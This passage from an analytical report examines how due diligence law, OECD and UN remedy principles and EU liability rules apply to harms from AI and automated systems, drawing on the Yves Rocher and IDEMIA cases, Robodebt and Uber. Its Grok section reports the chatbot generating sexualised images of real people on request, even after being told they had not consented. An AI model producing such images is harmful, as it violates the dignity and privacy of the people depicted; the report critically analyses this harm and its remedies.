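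The parties settled on 24 July 2023, according to Simmons & Simmons' case tracker, *French Duty of Vigilance* (2026). IDEMIA agreed to add stronger safeguards to its vigilance plan against harm from governments' use of its products, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenyan NGOs and IDEMIA settle over digital ID systems human rights risks*. The settlement shows that a company can cover its customers' conduct in a vigilance plan, but no court ruled on the claim, so whether the law requires this was left undecided.

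The new safeguards may matter mainly for later sales, because once a country depends on IDEMIA's equipment, withdrawing support could cut off people who use the system to reach public services. In its plan for 2023, IDEMIA (2023) wrote that governments and thousands of companies in more than 180 countries rely on it. For new sales, it could make delivery conditional on a data protection law or on another way for people without documents to register.

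### What X and xAI changed about Grok

xAI is American, so the French law does not apply to it, but the sexualised images that Grok made of people who had never asked for them are a good test of the reasoning. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million images in 11 days works out at about 270,000 a day, or 190 a minute. The watchdog extrapolated from a sample and counted images, not victims. It also did not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones, so the number of people harmed is unknown.

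X and xAI restricted the images in two stages:

| Date | Change | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | On X, only paying subscribers could have Grok create or edit images | Victims had spoken to the press, and Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, had contacted X urgently |
| 14 January 2026 | X said Grok would no longer edit photographs there to put real people in revealing clothing, whoever asked; it also blocked the creation of such images in countries where they are illegal | Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened a formal investigation, and California's attorney general announced one the same day |

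Victims' complaints alone do not seem to have been enough to bring about change, because women had been finding the pictures since December. The first change followed both press coverage and pressure from regulators, so the timing does not show which mattered more. Government action probably mattered more for the second, as X tightened its rules within days of losing access to two countries. But governments had learned about the images largely from victims and journalists, and might not have acted otherwise.

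The first change did little for the people in the pictures, because subscribers could still create the images. The British government objected that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Free users could still use Grok's separate app. Part of the second change depended on the law where the user was, so someone in a country without a ban could still request a picture of a woman in a country with one. That rule reduces X's legal exposure more reliably than it protects her. Reuters reporters who tested Grok later in January could still obtain sexualised images, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

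By the OECD's criteria, xAI at least contributed to the harm. Its safeguards were weak, and the misuse was foreseeable because people had used other image generators in the same way. xAI arguably caused the harm together with its users, because Grok made the pictures and posted them publicly.

TotalEnergies' defence that it has no control over its customers would be hard for xAI to use, because xAI could change what every user on X was able to make by changing its own system. The argument about causation is less clear, because Grok has many harmless uses. But users got the early pictures simply by asking Grok for an edit. After 9 January, X limited image editing to paying users, which tied the remaining harm on the platform more closely to X's business.

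When severe harm is already happening, the OECD advises companies to stop deploying a system until they can manage the risk. X could have switched off all editing of photographs of people at the start of January, although this would have blocked some harmless edits too. At the watchdog's estimated average rate, each day of delay before the first restriction added about 270,000 sexualised images.

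## Complaints, compensation and other remedy

Restricting Grok could prevent new sexualised images, but it could not delete the copies people had already saved. A company can nevertheless treat such a harm as over in its risk register. Suppose the hypothetical image service settles with 40 of the 2,000 people in its sexualised fakes, and the time limit for suing runs out for the rest. The company faces no further losses, so it closes the entry. Any of the other 1,960 people may still find the picture online, or hear that a new colleague has seen it.

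An assessment that starts from the people affected would keep the entry open. It would record when the company's exposure ended, what the company has done for the victims, and what the victims still need.

### What the company owes

Under Principle 22 of the United Nations Guiding Principles, companies that find they have "caused or contributed to adverse impacts" should provide a remedy or cooperate in providing one. This responsibility begins when a company identifies the harm, so victims do not have to sue first.

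In its AI guidance, the OECD describes the aim as restoring people, where possible, to the situation they would be in if the harm had not happened. It lists five kinds of remedy, which would look quite different for the applicants wrongly rejected by the sorting tool and for the people in the fakes:

| Remedy | A rejected applicant | A person in a sexualised fake |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | A fresh assessment while the job is still open | Deletion of the picture and of every copy the company can reach |
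| Compensation | Lost earnings | Lost earnings and the cost of therapy |
| Rehabilitation | Help with finding other work | Psychological care and legal help |
| Satisfaction | A letter admitting that the rejection was wrong | A public statement that the picture is fake, and an apology |
| Guarantee of non-repetition | Retraining or withdrawing the tool | Blocking such requests |

One person may need several of these remedies, and some are available only for a short time. Once the employer has filled the job, for example, the applicant can no longer get a fresh assessment for it, and compensation may be the best remedy left.

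The OECD lists provisions in other frameworks that match its own on remedy. The list includes provisions from the EU's Digital Services Act and corporate due diligence directive, but none from the AI Act, the NIST framework or the ISO standards. A developer could therefore follow all three and never plan how to remedy a harm. The AI Act's short section on remedies provides for complaints and explanations but does not require anyone to repair the harm.

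### From a rejection to a claim

A rejected applicant can't claim anything until she learns that software scored her. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The applicant would ask the employer, which may know that her score was low but not that the system marks down anyone with a career gap. Article 86 does not help a woman shown in a sexualised deepfake, because nobody has made a decision about her.

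It is also unclear whether applicants can use this right yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement of the rules for recruitment tools to December 2027 covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Those sections include the rules that define a high-risk system. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so its date did not change, but an employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027 and that there is nothing to explain before then.

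Data protection law already offers a partial remedy by letting people ask how a fully automated decision about them works. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning would probably apply to an employer that rejects low-scoring applicants without reading their applications.

The person affected then has to find the company responsible. The applicant can ask the employer which company made the tool, but the woman in the fake may have only the picture to go on. The AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output as artificial, but the mark does not have to name the company.

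Evidence of discrimination is hard to get. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that Galina Meister, whom a German company had twice turned down for a job, had no right to know whether it had hired someone else. The court added that a refusal to tell her anything could count against the company in a discrimination claim. An applicant rejected by software has the same difficulty, and would also need to know how the software scored thousands of other people.

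In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped victims prove their claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, in some cases before the victim had sued. If the victim proved that the company was at fault, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims can still rely on contract law and other national liability rules, as LexisNexis' *EU product liability for AI and software* (2025) notes, but these differ from country to country.

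The applicant must then prove that the tool caused her loss. Even if it marked her down unfairly, she may have been competing with nine other qualified people, so a fair tool would have given her perhaps a one-in-ten chance of getting the job. A court that asks whether she would more likely than not have been hired has to answer no. Some legal systems, including France's, can compensate people for losing a chance, which suits this harm better.

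Finally, she needs a body that can order something:

| Body | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority under the AI Act | Demand changes to a system or its withdrawal | Award her compensation |
| Data protection authority | Fine the company and restrict how it uses data | Award her compensation |
| Court | Award compensation and issue injunctions | Start a case by itself |
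| OECD national contact point | Mediate and make recommendations | Compel the company to take part |

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the complainant has no right under the Act to a decision. The people in the fakes can use this route sooner than the applicant. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2026 as the date from which the EU's ban on AI systems that make such images applies.

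### What the new product liability law covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes it easier to get evidence and prove cause, though only for some harms. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for damage its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a user's device or in the cloud, and AI developers as manufacturers.

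In the European Union, someone who sues a company and presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causal link that is excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity, if the claimant shows that it is likely. In a case about AI, the claimant does not have to explain how the system's characteristics make the proof difficult.

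Under the directive, the company also cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability towards the injured person, and it remains liable for defects that arise through updates or machine learning under its control. Its liability is not reduced because someone else contributed to the damage, so the image service could not pay less by blaming the user who requested the picture. But the claimant would first have to establish that the service was defective, and the company could argue that a tool that obeys an illegal request is working as designed. The directive requires courts to consider reasonably foreseeable use when judging a defect, including some misuse, and they will have to decide whether that includes making sexualised fakes.

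The main limit is the type of damage. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. It states that financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

| Harm | Would the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A defective chatbot causes a user's death | Yes |
| An AI agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, though there may be no loss to compensate if a free backup exists |
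| A person appears in a sexualised fake | Only for a medically recognised psychological injury |
| A qualified applicant loses the chance of a job | No |
| People stop trusting news photographs | No |

Daisy Dixon's rage at what Grok's users had done to her would not be enough by itself for compensation under the directive. The chatbot case is also less certain than the table suggests, because the directive does not treat information as a product. A developer may argue that an answer that led to a death was information, and the victim's family would have to show that the software that produced it was defective.

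The directive still allows other claims, such as those for discrimination or breaches of data protection law. But its uneven coverage could influence which harms companies work to prevent. A developer now has more reason to prevent injuries than unfair rejections, so a register that ranks harms by expected liability would move injuries up and leave unfair rejections near the bottom.

Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their right to claim normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Systems already on sale mostly stay under the old law, but a substantial modification can bring them under the new one.

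Each country also has to write the directive into its own law, because a directive does not by itself give people claims against private companies. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August 2026, and another 12 countries had drafts. Compensation for pain and suffering will still vary with national law, so the same psychological injury may bring a much larger award in one country than in another.

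### Complaints to the OECD's national contact points

People who cannot or do not want to sue can go to a national contact point, which handles complaints that companies have not followed the OECD's guidelines. Fifty-two governments have one. Anyone from any country can complain about a company operating in or from the contact point's country. The complaint does not have to fit a legal category of damage, so the rejected applicant could bring hers. The company does not have to take part.

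The contact points received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026). They closed 56 cases that year and rejected 26 of these at the first assessment. Seven of the other 30, or one in eight of all closed cases, ended in an agreement, which may promise a better policy without giving the complainants anything. Cases that passed the first assessment took 883 days on average, about twice the recommended time.

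The system works least well for people acting alone. Individuals filed 71% of new complaints in 2025, but of the cases closed that year, the contact points had accepted only 39% from individuals, compared with 86% from NGOs. The OECD suggests that individuals may struggle to build a viable case or misunderstand what a contact point can do. Both problems would be worse for someone who has to explain software she has never seen.

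When the parties reached no agreement, the contact points almost always made recommendations, and in seven cases they found that the company had breached the guidelines. They rarely follow up afterwards. They had planned to follow up 16 of the cases concluded in 2024 but reported on only six in 2025. Companies had carried out all the recommendations in two of these cases and none in another two, and the contact points drew no conclusion about the other two.

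Agreements can also come late. Bonsucro, a certification body for sugar, reached one with three NGOs in 2025, three years after the British contact point had published its findings, so the annual figures may miss some successes. Even so, remedy seems to have been rare for a long time. OECD Watch's *Report finds only two OECD Natl. Contact Point cases brought by NGOs* (2019) counted two NGO complaints that led to remedy in 2018. Its *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024* reports three agreements reached through contact points and one reached outside them. It also found that contact points have fewer than two permanent employees on average.

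Few of these complaints concern AI so far. In 2025 the contact points received 13 complaints about information and communication companies, a group that includes AI developers and social media. The group's share of all complaints was nearly double its historical average. The clearest case of alleged harm by an algorithm is a complaint about Uber that a transport workers' union filed with the Dutch contact point in April 2021. The union objected, among other things, to how Uber blocked drivers' accounts. The two sides could not agree on terms for mediation. According to the OECD's summary, the contact point found in May 2025 that Uber's practices fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and complaint handling, particularly given the risks of algorithmic decisions. It recommended that drivers get an effective way to complain, but it could not order Uber to reinstate or pay anyone.

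In 2020 a French human rights association made a similar complaint to an authority with stronger powers, France's data protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The case passed to the Dutch regulator, which in August 2026 fined Uber almost €825 million for suspending and deactivating drivers without human involvement, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber is appealing and denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It also says few people were affected, citing 126 drivers in Europe deactivated over low ratings in 2021.

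None of the fine compensates the drivers, and it does not measure their losses, because the regulator calculated it from Uber's turnover. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that a digital rights group is preparing a class action to seek compensation. If the fine survives the appeal, Uber could pay more than the drivers lost without any of the money reaching them. A company that judged its record by what it had paid would count this harm as settled. An assessment therefore needs to record what the company paid separately from what the victims received.

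### When the authority's books show a debt

Two governments have had to repay people on a large scale after automated systems harmed them. Neither case involved a modern AI model, but the accounts of both are unusually public, so readers can compare what each authority first recorded with what it later owed.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for overpaid welfare recipients by comparing the income they had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match, it often divided the annual figure by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight. A student might have earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits. The scheme would calculate that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported no income. The government would demand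 money back, and she would have to prove that she did not owe it, perhaps with payslips several years old.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority reclaimed childcare benefits from parents it suspected of fraud, often demanding a whole year's payments back because of a small mistake. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to select applications for checks, and a foreign nationality could raise a parent's risk score. Harsh legislation and decisions by officials also caused much of the harm.

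| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| In the authority's books | Debts owed by welfare recipients; planned savings of well over A$1 billion | Debts owed by parents |
| First outside count or estimate | Individual tribunal cases from 2017 | 232 families, in an ombudsman's report of 2017 |
| People harmed, as later established | About 433,000 | More than 30,000 parents, as well as their children |
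| Money later owed | A$751 million in repayments, then A$112 million and A$475 million in settlements | About €500 million set aside in 2020; later estimates above €5 billion |

The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion. The first settlement, of A$112 million including legal costs, came to less than A$300 per person. The government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025, after a Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence about what officials knew. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts, a harm that repayment cannot remedy.

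In both cases, the victims' losses were first recorded in the accounts as income. An authority checking those accounts for signs of harm would have found a programme that was doing well. A company can make the same mistake. If an insurer's AI system wrongly refuses claims, the insurer's costs fall, and if the sorting tool wrongly rejects applicants, employers save hours of reading. An assessor should therefore check whether some of a system's reported savings are other people's losses.

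The Dutch data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its discriminatory use of nationality data. A register that recorded only this fine would have shown less than a thousandth of the amount the government later expected to pay. That amount is itself an inexact measure of harm, because the government promised every recognised parent at least €30,000, whatever they had lost. Both governments paid from public funds after years of political pressure, whereas a private company might have gone bankrupt or never faced an inquiry.

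The early complaints could have limited the damage. From 2017, Australian tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings, but it continued the scheme for more than two years. Each successful complainant cleared their own debt, but officials did not apply the reasoning to everyone else.

### How complaints can correct the harm map

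Under Principle 29, a company should set up or join a complaint mechanism that affected people can use directly. According to Shift's *Pillar 3*, which reproduces the UN text, the mechanism lets the company put harm right before it grows and look for patterns in complaints that reveal systemic problems. Complaints do not have to allege a human rights abuse. A job applicant could simply write that six employers each rejected her within a minute.

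One such complaint proves little, but 30 similar ones should lead the developer to look for a common cause. If it finds one, it should add the cause to its harm map, name the group affected, and look for others who suffered the same harm but didn't complain. This last step was missing in Australia. The OECD likewise expects companies to use tracking to find harms they overlooked and to apply what they learn in their next assessment.

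A company should not rank harms by the number of complaints. Suppose half of the image service's 10,000 business customers complain about faulty output, but only 2% of the 2,000 people shown in the fakes complain, because most don't know that the pictures exist or which service made them. The company would receive 5,000 complaints about the output and 40 about the fakes, and would again put the harms in the wrong order.

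An AI image service could estimate how many victims don't complain by checking a random sample of its pictures. Suppose it makes 10 million pictures a year and receives 40 complaints about sexualised fakes. If it finds 20 such fakes in a sample of 100,000 pictures, it has probably made about 2,000, so roughly one victim in 50 complains. If complaints fell to 20 the next year, the service could check a new sample to see whether there were fewer fakes or whether victims had found it harder to complain.

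### When the company runs the channel

Principle 31 sets out eight criteria for complaint mechanisms. The last applies only to those that companies help to run:

1. **Legitimate:** the people it is for trust it, and someone is accountable for its fairness.
2. **Accessible:** they know about it and get help with barriers such as language, cost or fear of reprisal.
3. **Predictable:** the procedure is clear, with an indicative time for each stage.
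4. **Equitable:** complainants can get the information, advice and expertise they need.
5. **Transparent:** they hear about progress, and the public can see how well the mechanism performs.
6. **Rights-compatible:** outcomes respect international human rights.
7. **A source of continuous learning:** the company uses complaints to prevent further harm.
8. **Based on engagement and dialogue:** the company consults users about the design and seeks agreed solutions.

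These criteria are hard to meet when the company also decides the outcome. Uber says its policies include human reviews and ways to dispute a suspension, but the Dutch contact point found its complaint handling inadequate. If Amani Al-Khatahtbeh's allegations are true, X's statistics might have counted her reports as resolved even though other users could still see the pictures.

People who depend on the company for their income may not complain at all. In Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, a data worker called Grace described how managers searched for the person who leaked the information after a Swedish newspaper reported in February on intimate recordings captured by Meta's smart glasses. She recalled them saying, "If we find you, we are going to deal with you." Workers would probably not use a complaint form that goes to the same managers, and a harm map based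 on it would show no problem.

The UN holds that a company cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide its outcome alone. According to the UN commentary quoted by Shift, the two sides should look for an agreed solution, and an independent third party should decide if they can't find one. The complaints mechanism also must not block access to the courts. An image service that offered €500 to anyone who promised not to sue would fail this test. If it also required silence, other victims could not hear about the case and recognise their own in it, and the service would lose the chance to learn from them.

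An independent complaints body costs money, and a small developer may receive too few complaints to justify one. Several companies could share a body through an industry association. Under Principle 30, an association that has its own human rights standards should provide such a mechanism. The body could send each company anonymous details of the complaints, so that the company learns about the harm without learning who complained. The body, not the company, should close each case, after asking the complainant whether the problem has been addressed, for example whether a picture has been removed or an application reviewed again.

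## What the courts and regulators have enforced

In March 2026 a Paris court ordered the parent company of the French cosmetics group Yves Rocher to pay damages, the first such award under the French vigilance law of 2017. In April 2018 the group's managers had exchanged e-mails about a trade union that had established itself in one of its Turkish factories. They feared that labour costs there could rise by 40% within one to three years. The factory had already begun to dismiss union members, but the group's vigilance plans for 2017 and 2018 did not mention the risk to union members.

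Yves Rocher itself put those e-mails before the court. Most companies covered by the law have never had to defend a vigilance plan there.

### Few lawsuits and fewer judgments

Gérard-Rodriguez (2025), in *Eight Years of the Duty of Vigilance Law*, counts 30 formal notices and 13 lawsuits that became public between 2017 and 2024, when the law covered an estimated 280 companies. By 19 March 2026, the Simmons & Simmons tracker listed 16 lawsuits. These involve only 11 companies, because claimants have sued TotalEnergies four times and the bank BNP Paribas three times. A court has since given judgment in one of the ten cases then pending, the climate claim against TotalEnergies.

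| Result | Lawsuits | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants won at least in part | 3 | La Poste, Yves Rocher, TotalEnergies (climate) |
| Claimants lost on the merits | 1 | SNCF |
| Claim failed on procedure | 2 | TotalEnergies (Uganda and Tanzania), Suez |
| Settlement | 1 | IDEMIA |
| Still pending in March 2026 | 9 | BNP Paribas (3), TotalEnergies (2), Carrefour, Casino, Danone, EDF |

La Tribune's *Devoir de vigilance* (2026) reports that one of the three wins is not final because TotalEnergies has appealed. Associations are still bringing new complaints. On 3 December 2026, three of them served formal notice on Roullier, an agricultural supplies group, over risks to health and the environment around Gabès in Tunisia, according to Boursorama's *Devoir de vigilance* (2026). The notice may lead to a lawsuit.

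The courts spent much of the first eight years on procedure. The law did not name the court responsible, and Parliament gave the Paris court exclusive jurisdiction only in December 2021. The first lawsuit, about TotalEnergies' oil projects in Uganda and Tanzania, failed in 2023 because the claims had changed too much since the formal notice. The judge complained that the law set "monumental goals" without clear standards. The claim against Suez, over an incident that left the Chilean city of Osorno without drinking water for ten days, failed because the claimants had sued the wrong company in the group.

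In June 2024 the Paris appeal court ruled that a lawsuit may include claims and evidence that were not in the formal notice, and may concern a newer plan, as long as it deals with substantially the same failings. The ruling helped the people challenging EDF over a wind farm in Mexico. But they had sent their notice in September 2019 and still had no judgment on the merits in March 2026, and a company can replace an AI model several times in six and a half years.

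### What SNCF's unions could not show

In February 2025 the Paris court dismissed a claim by trade unions against SNCF, the state railway. SNCF was breaking up its freight subsidiary, and the unions expected job losses and higher carbon dioxide emissions as goods moved from trains to lorries. They argued that SNCF's vigilance plan had not properly assessed either risk. According to Gérard-Rodriguez, the court found that the unions had not sufficiently identified which risks were missing. Simmons & Simmons adds that the unions' evidence was not detailed and concrete enough to require a change to the risk map.

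The court was reasonable to ask for more detail, because otherwise anyone could force a company to rewrite its plan just by naming a fear. But the company usually holds the details. The SNCF unions had members inside the business and still didn't provide enough, and someone rejected by the application-sorting tool would have only a single e-mail from an employer to start with.

Paired applications that differ only in a two-year gap would be stronger evidence for her than her own story. If the tool scored the version with the gap lower in 170 of 200 pairs, a carers' group could identify both the missing risk and its cause. The group would need access to the tool, but the vigilance law doesn't require developers to provide it.

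### The dismissals at the Flormar factory

Yves Rocher bought 51% of two Turkish companies that made and sold the cosmetics brand Flormar in 2012. The founder's two sons kept the remaining shares and ran the business from day to day. In January 2018 the union Petrol-İş began recruiting at the factory in Gebze, near Istanbul. By April it had signed up 157 of the 379 workers, enough for official recognition, which the Turkish company challenged in court.

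The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement rendu le 12 Mars 2026* (2026) records that the first union members lost their jobs in March 2018. By September the company had dismissed about 132 of them, and dismissals continued until July 2019. Turkish labour inspectors reported "union oppression" at the factory. An audit that Yves Rocher ordered in July 2018 described how Turkish employers kept unions out, for example by using informers on the factory floor.

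One woman testified that a manager had offered her a promotion if she left the union. She refused and was out of work by April 2019. She then lost her case in Turkey and had to pay the other side's costs. Another worker described an anonymous reporting line through which managers encouraged staff to denounce colleagues who revealed their pay or took photographs at work. He said informers received promotions. The court made no finding about this line, but a company could easily present such a line to outsiders as a channel for raising concerns.

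### French law for a factory in Turkey

The law of the country where the damage occurs normally governs a claim of this kind. Turkish law allowed only two years to sue, which would have ended the case at once. But under an EU regulation, a court can apply its own country's law if that law protects an interest the country considers fundamental and the case has a close enough link to the country.

The Paris court decided that the vigilance law meets this standard. It relied on the parliamentary debates, in which the law's sponsors said that victims abroad should be able to get compensation from the French parent company. The case was linked to France because Yves Rocher has its head office and drew up its plans there.

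French law allows five years to sue. Even that would have been too short for some workers if the court had counted from their dismissal. Yves Rocher published its plans for 2017 and 2018 only in June 2020, after receiving a formal notice. The court counted from that date because nobody outside the company could have checked the plans earlier, so the late publication extended the period in which people could sue.

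### A map without the subsidiaries

Both plans covered only the risks at suppliers and subcontractors. Yves Rocher argued that it had started where it had the least oversight and rated the risks highest, and that it had added its own operations from 2019. The law allows a company to set priorities, but Yves Rocher had left out a whole category of companies that the law names. An auditor it hired in 2020 pointed out the same gap.

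The court held that neither a code of conduct nor the measures taken after the dismissals could make up for omitting the risk. Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen conclude in *The Yves Rocher Judgment* that before a company decides what to tackle first, it needs a documented method that covers everything within the law's scope. An AI developer might make a similar mistake by examining the firms that label its data but assuming that its own products are under control.

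### Six of 81 workers

| Workers | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Had signed a settlement with the Turkish company in 2019 | 72 | Claims inadmissible |
| Had won a case in Turkey | 1 | Nothing, because he showed no further harm |
| Sent only a copy of an identity card | 2 | Nothing, for lack of evidence |
| Described the circumstances of their dismissal | 6 | €5,000 for moral harm and €3,000 for economic loss |

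The women had asked for €70,000 each and the men for €45,000. Petrol-İş received €40,000, and the associations Sherpa and ActionAid France each received the symbolic euro they had requested. The damages totalled €88,002, plus €1,000 in costs for each successful claimant. The court gave no detailed reasons for the amounts, according to Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law*.

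The workers had also complained of unsafe conditions, sexual harassment and discrimination against women. The court accepted that workers' statements, backed by the inspectors and the audit, proved the attack on the union, but it found no objective evidence beyond the statements for the other complaints. These things may still have happened. Harassment rarely leaves the kind of record that a wave of dismissals does, so this standard of proof works against people who are harassed.

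The settlement excluded far more people than the lack of evidence did. In March 2019, the workers who signed it declared that they had no further claims against their employer. Yves Rocher was not a party to the agreement, but the court let the company rely on that declaration and found that the 72 had shown no separate harm. "We were forced to accept the agreement because we were hungry," one of them testified, according to a statement by the claimants that World March of Women (2026) published. They had been protesting outside the factory for more than 300 days.

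French courts compensate people for their losses and try not to compensate the same loss twice. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Promise and the Limits of the Yves Rocher Judgement* (2026) objects that the Turkish employer and the French parent broke different duties, and that a payment for lost wages does not obviously cover an injury to a fundamental right. The court could have avoided double compensation by deducting the settlement money from the damages, leaving the 72 with a claim to any difference. As things stand, people who cannot afford to wait eight years have to sign away a claim whose value they don't know.

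Yves Rocher could appeal, but the ruling took effect immediately. The commentary by Bright and colleagues, dated 1 August 2026, mentions no appeal.

### Would a better map have saved their jobs?

France's Constitutional Council reviewed the law in 2017 and said that a company would be liable only if its breach had directly caused the damage. Yves Rocher argued that the local managers had dismissed the workers and hidden what they were doing, and that a better plan would at most have given the workers a chance of keeping their jobs.

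The court looked first at what the parent company knew. Before the purchase in 2012, the consultancy Mercer had warned it that Turkish employers tended to avoid unions, and had named Petrol-İş as the union most likely to appear. The International Labour Organization had published several reports on attacks on trade unionists in Turkey. The e-mails of April 2018 showed that the parent knew about its subsidiary's campaign against the union. Yves Rocher said it had reacted in June 2018 with an action plan and a change of management, and the court took this as an admission that it had the power to intervene. The court concluded that taking the risk into account would have prevented the harm.

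The court did not say what a better plan would have contained or why the Turkish managers would have obeyed it, so its reasoning seems to be missing a step. According to Bright and colleagues, critics say the court came close to presuming that a defective map caused the harm.

One of the six workers lost his job on 23 March 2018, before the e-mails and before Yves Rocher presented its plan for 2017 to shareholders in May. The other five lost theirs between January and July 2019, after the audit and the action plan. If changing the management did not save those five jobs, listing the risk on the company's risk map might not have either. But the dates also undermine the company's claim that it had dealt with the problem as soon as it heard of it.

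The court could have taken a middle course and compensated the workers for a lost chance. If a proper plan would have had a 40% chance of saving a worker's job, a worker who lost €8,000 would receive €3,200. This would reflect the uncertainty better, though the 40% would itself be a guess.

There is also a case for a presumption that the company can rebut, because a worker cannot prove what managers in Brittany would have done with information they never wrote down, while the company at least has the documents. If the developer of the sorting tool left career gaps off its map, a court might presume that naming them would have prevented the rejections. The developer could rebut this by showing that it had tried to retrain the tool and failed.

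### When the repair becomes evidence

The second criticism is that the court used Yves Rocher's own corrective measures against it. A company that knows this may hesitate to fix a problem quickly, in case a court asks why it did not act sooner. For example, an image service that blocked sexualised fakes within a day of a scandal would have shown that it could have blocked them before the scandal.

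Bright and colleagues advise companies to repair harm anyway, and to keep records showing that they also tried to prevent it. Delay would usually be a poor legal strategy, since each new victim could bring a new claim. Under a rule of evidence in American federal courts, a later repair cannot be used to prove negligence, but it can be used to prove that the defendant had control or that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant denies it. The Paris court, which had already found the fault in the map, used the measures in much the same way, to show that the parent company could intervene.

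### Enforcement in Germany

Germany's supply chain law has applied since 2023 and has covered companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country since 2024. A federal agency, BAFA, enforces it, whereas France relies on lawsuits, as Wolters Kluwer's *(Beyond) cosmetic compliance?* points out. BAFA can fine large companies up to 2% of their worldwide turnover, but the law creates no right to damages.

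Complaining to BAFA is much cheaper than suing. If people can substantiate that a company's breach has violated their rights or is about to, the agency has to investigate. In April 2023, human rights groups and a union from Bangladesh complained to BAFA about Amazon and IKEA over factory safety.

That summer, lorry drivers for a Polish haulier went on strike over unpaid wages at Gräfenhausen, a motorway stop near Frankfurt. BAFA questioned German companies whose goods the drivers may have carried, and the drivers ended the strike in September after they were paid. The press and the unions were also pushing for a solution, so the agency's contribution is unclear. Still, the drivers got money within months, which nobody has achieved with the French law.

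However, an agency depends on the government. In September 2025 the German cabinet proposed to abolish companies' duty to report and to reserve fines for serious breaches. In France, the claimants brought the Yves Rocher case themselves, so a government that disliked it could not have told them to drop it.

### The EU directive after the Omnibus

The European Union adopted its own due diligence directive in 2024 and soon decided to cut it back through a package of changes called Omnibus I.

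| | Directive of 2024 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| First companies have to comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |
| Liability to victims | Common EU rules | National law |

The European Commission also proposed narrowing the definition of stakeholders, the people a company has to engage with. The new definition would exclude consumers but keep workers, their representatives, and individuals and communities whom the company could directly affect. A woman shown in a sexualised fake image would fit this definition if the directive applied to the image service. People who no longer trust news photographs probably would not, because the effect on each person is too indirect.

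Yves Rocher cited the changes in its defence. The Paris court replied that the EU had given up on common liability rules but had not forbidden member states to have their own. Victims can therefore still use the French law, and their chances will depend on where the parent company has its head office. Wolters Kluwer describes France as the only jurisdiction with a tested system of civil liability for failures of due diligence.

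### Changed conduct or better paperwork

Companies have produced documents because of these laws, but the documents are not evidence that anyone is safer. La Poste rewrote its risk map, IDEMIA amended its plan, and Yves Rocher has published plans for every year from 2017 to 2024.

In *Human Rights Due Diligence and the Risk of Cosmetic Compliance* (2019), Ingrid Landau warned that a law requiring a process can end up rewarding companies for having the process, even if the harm continues. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman had earlier found a similar problem in employment law. Employers responded to vague bans on discrimination by creating policies and complaints offices, and judges came to accept these as signs of compliance. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined 1,024 federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred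 to such structures without asking whether they worked.

Surya Deva's *Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence Laws in Europe* (2023) asks whether these laws are a mirage for the people they are meant to protect. Deva argues that due diligence alone will not change the power of large companies, and that states also need other tools, such as outright prohibitions. One example is the EU's ban on AI systems that make sexualised deepfakes, which applies whether or not a provider's risk map lists such deepfakes.

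So far, the French judges have not deferred to companies' compliance paperwork in the way Edelman's research would predict. La Poste pointed to its top ranking from a rating agency and Yves Rocher to its code of conduct, and neither company won on that basis. Yves Rocher's published plans also unintentionally helped the workers, because anyone who read them could see that the subsidiaries were missing. Without a published plan, the workers would have had to prove what the company had failed to consider. But these are a handful of judgments from two specialised chambers in Paris, and a plan that nobody challenges can remain cosmetic.

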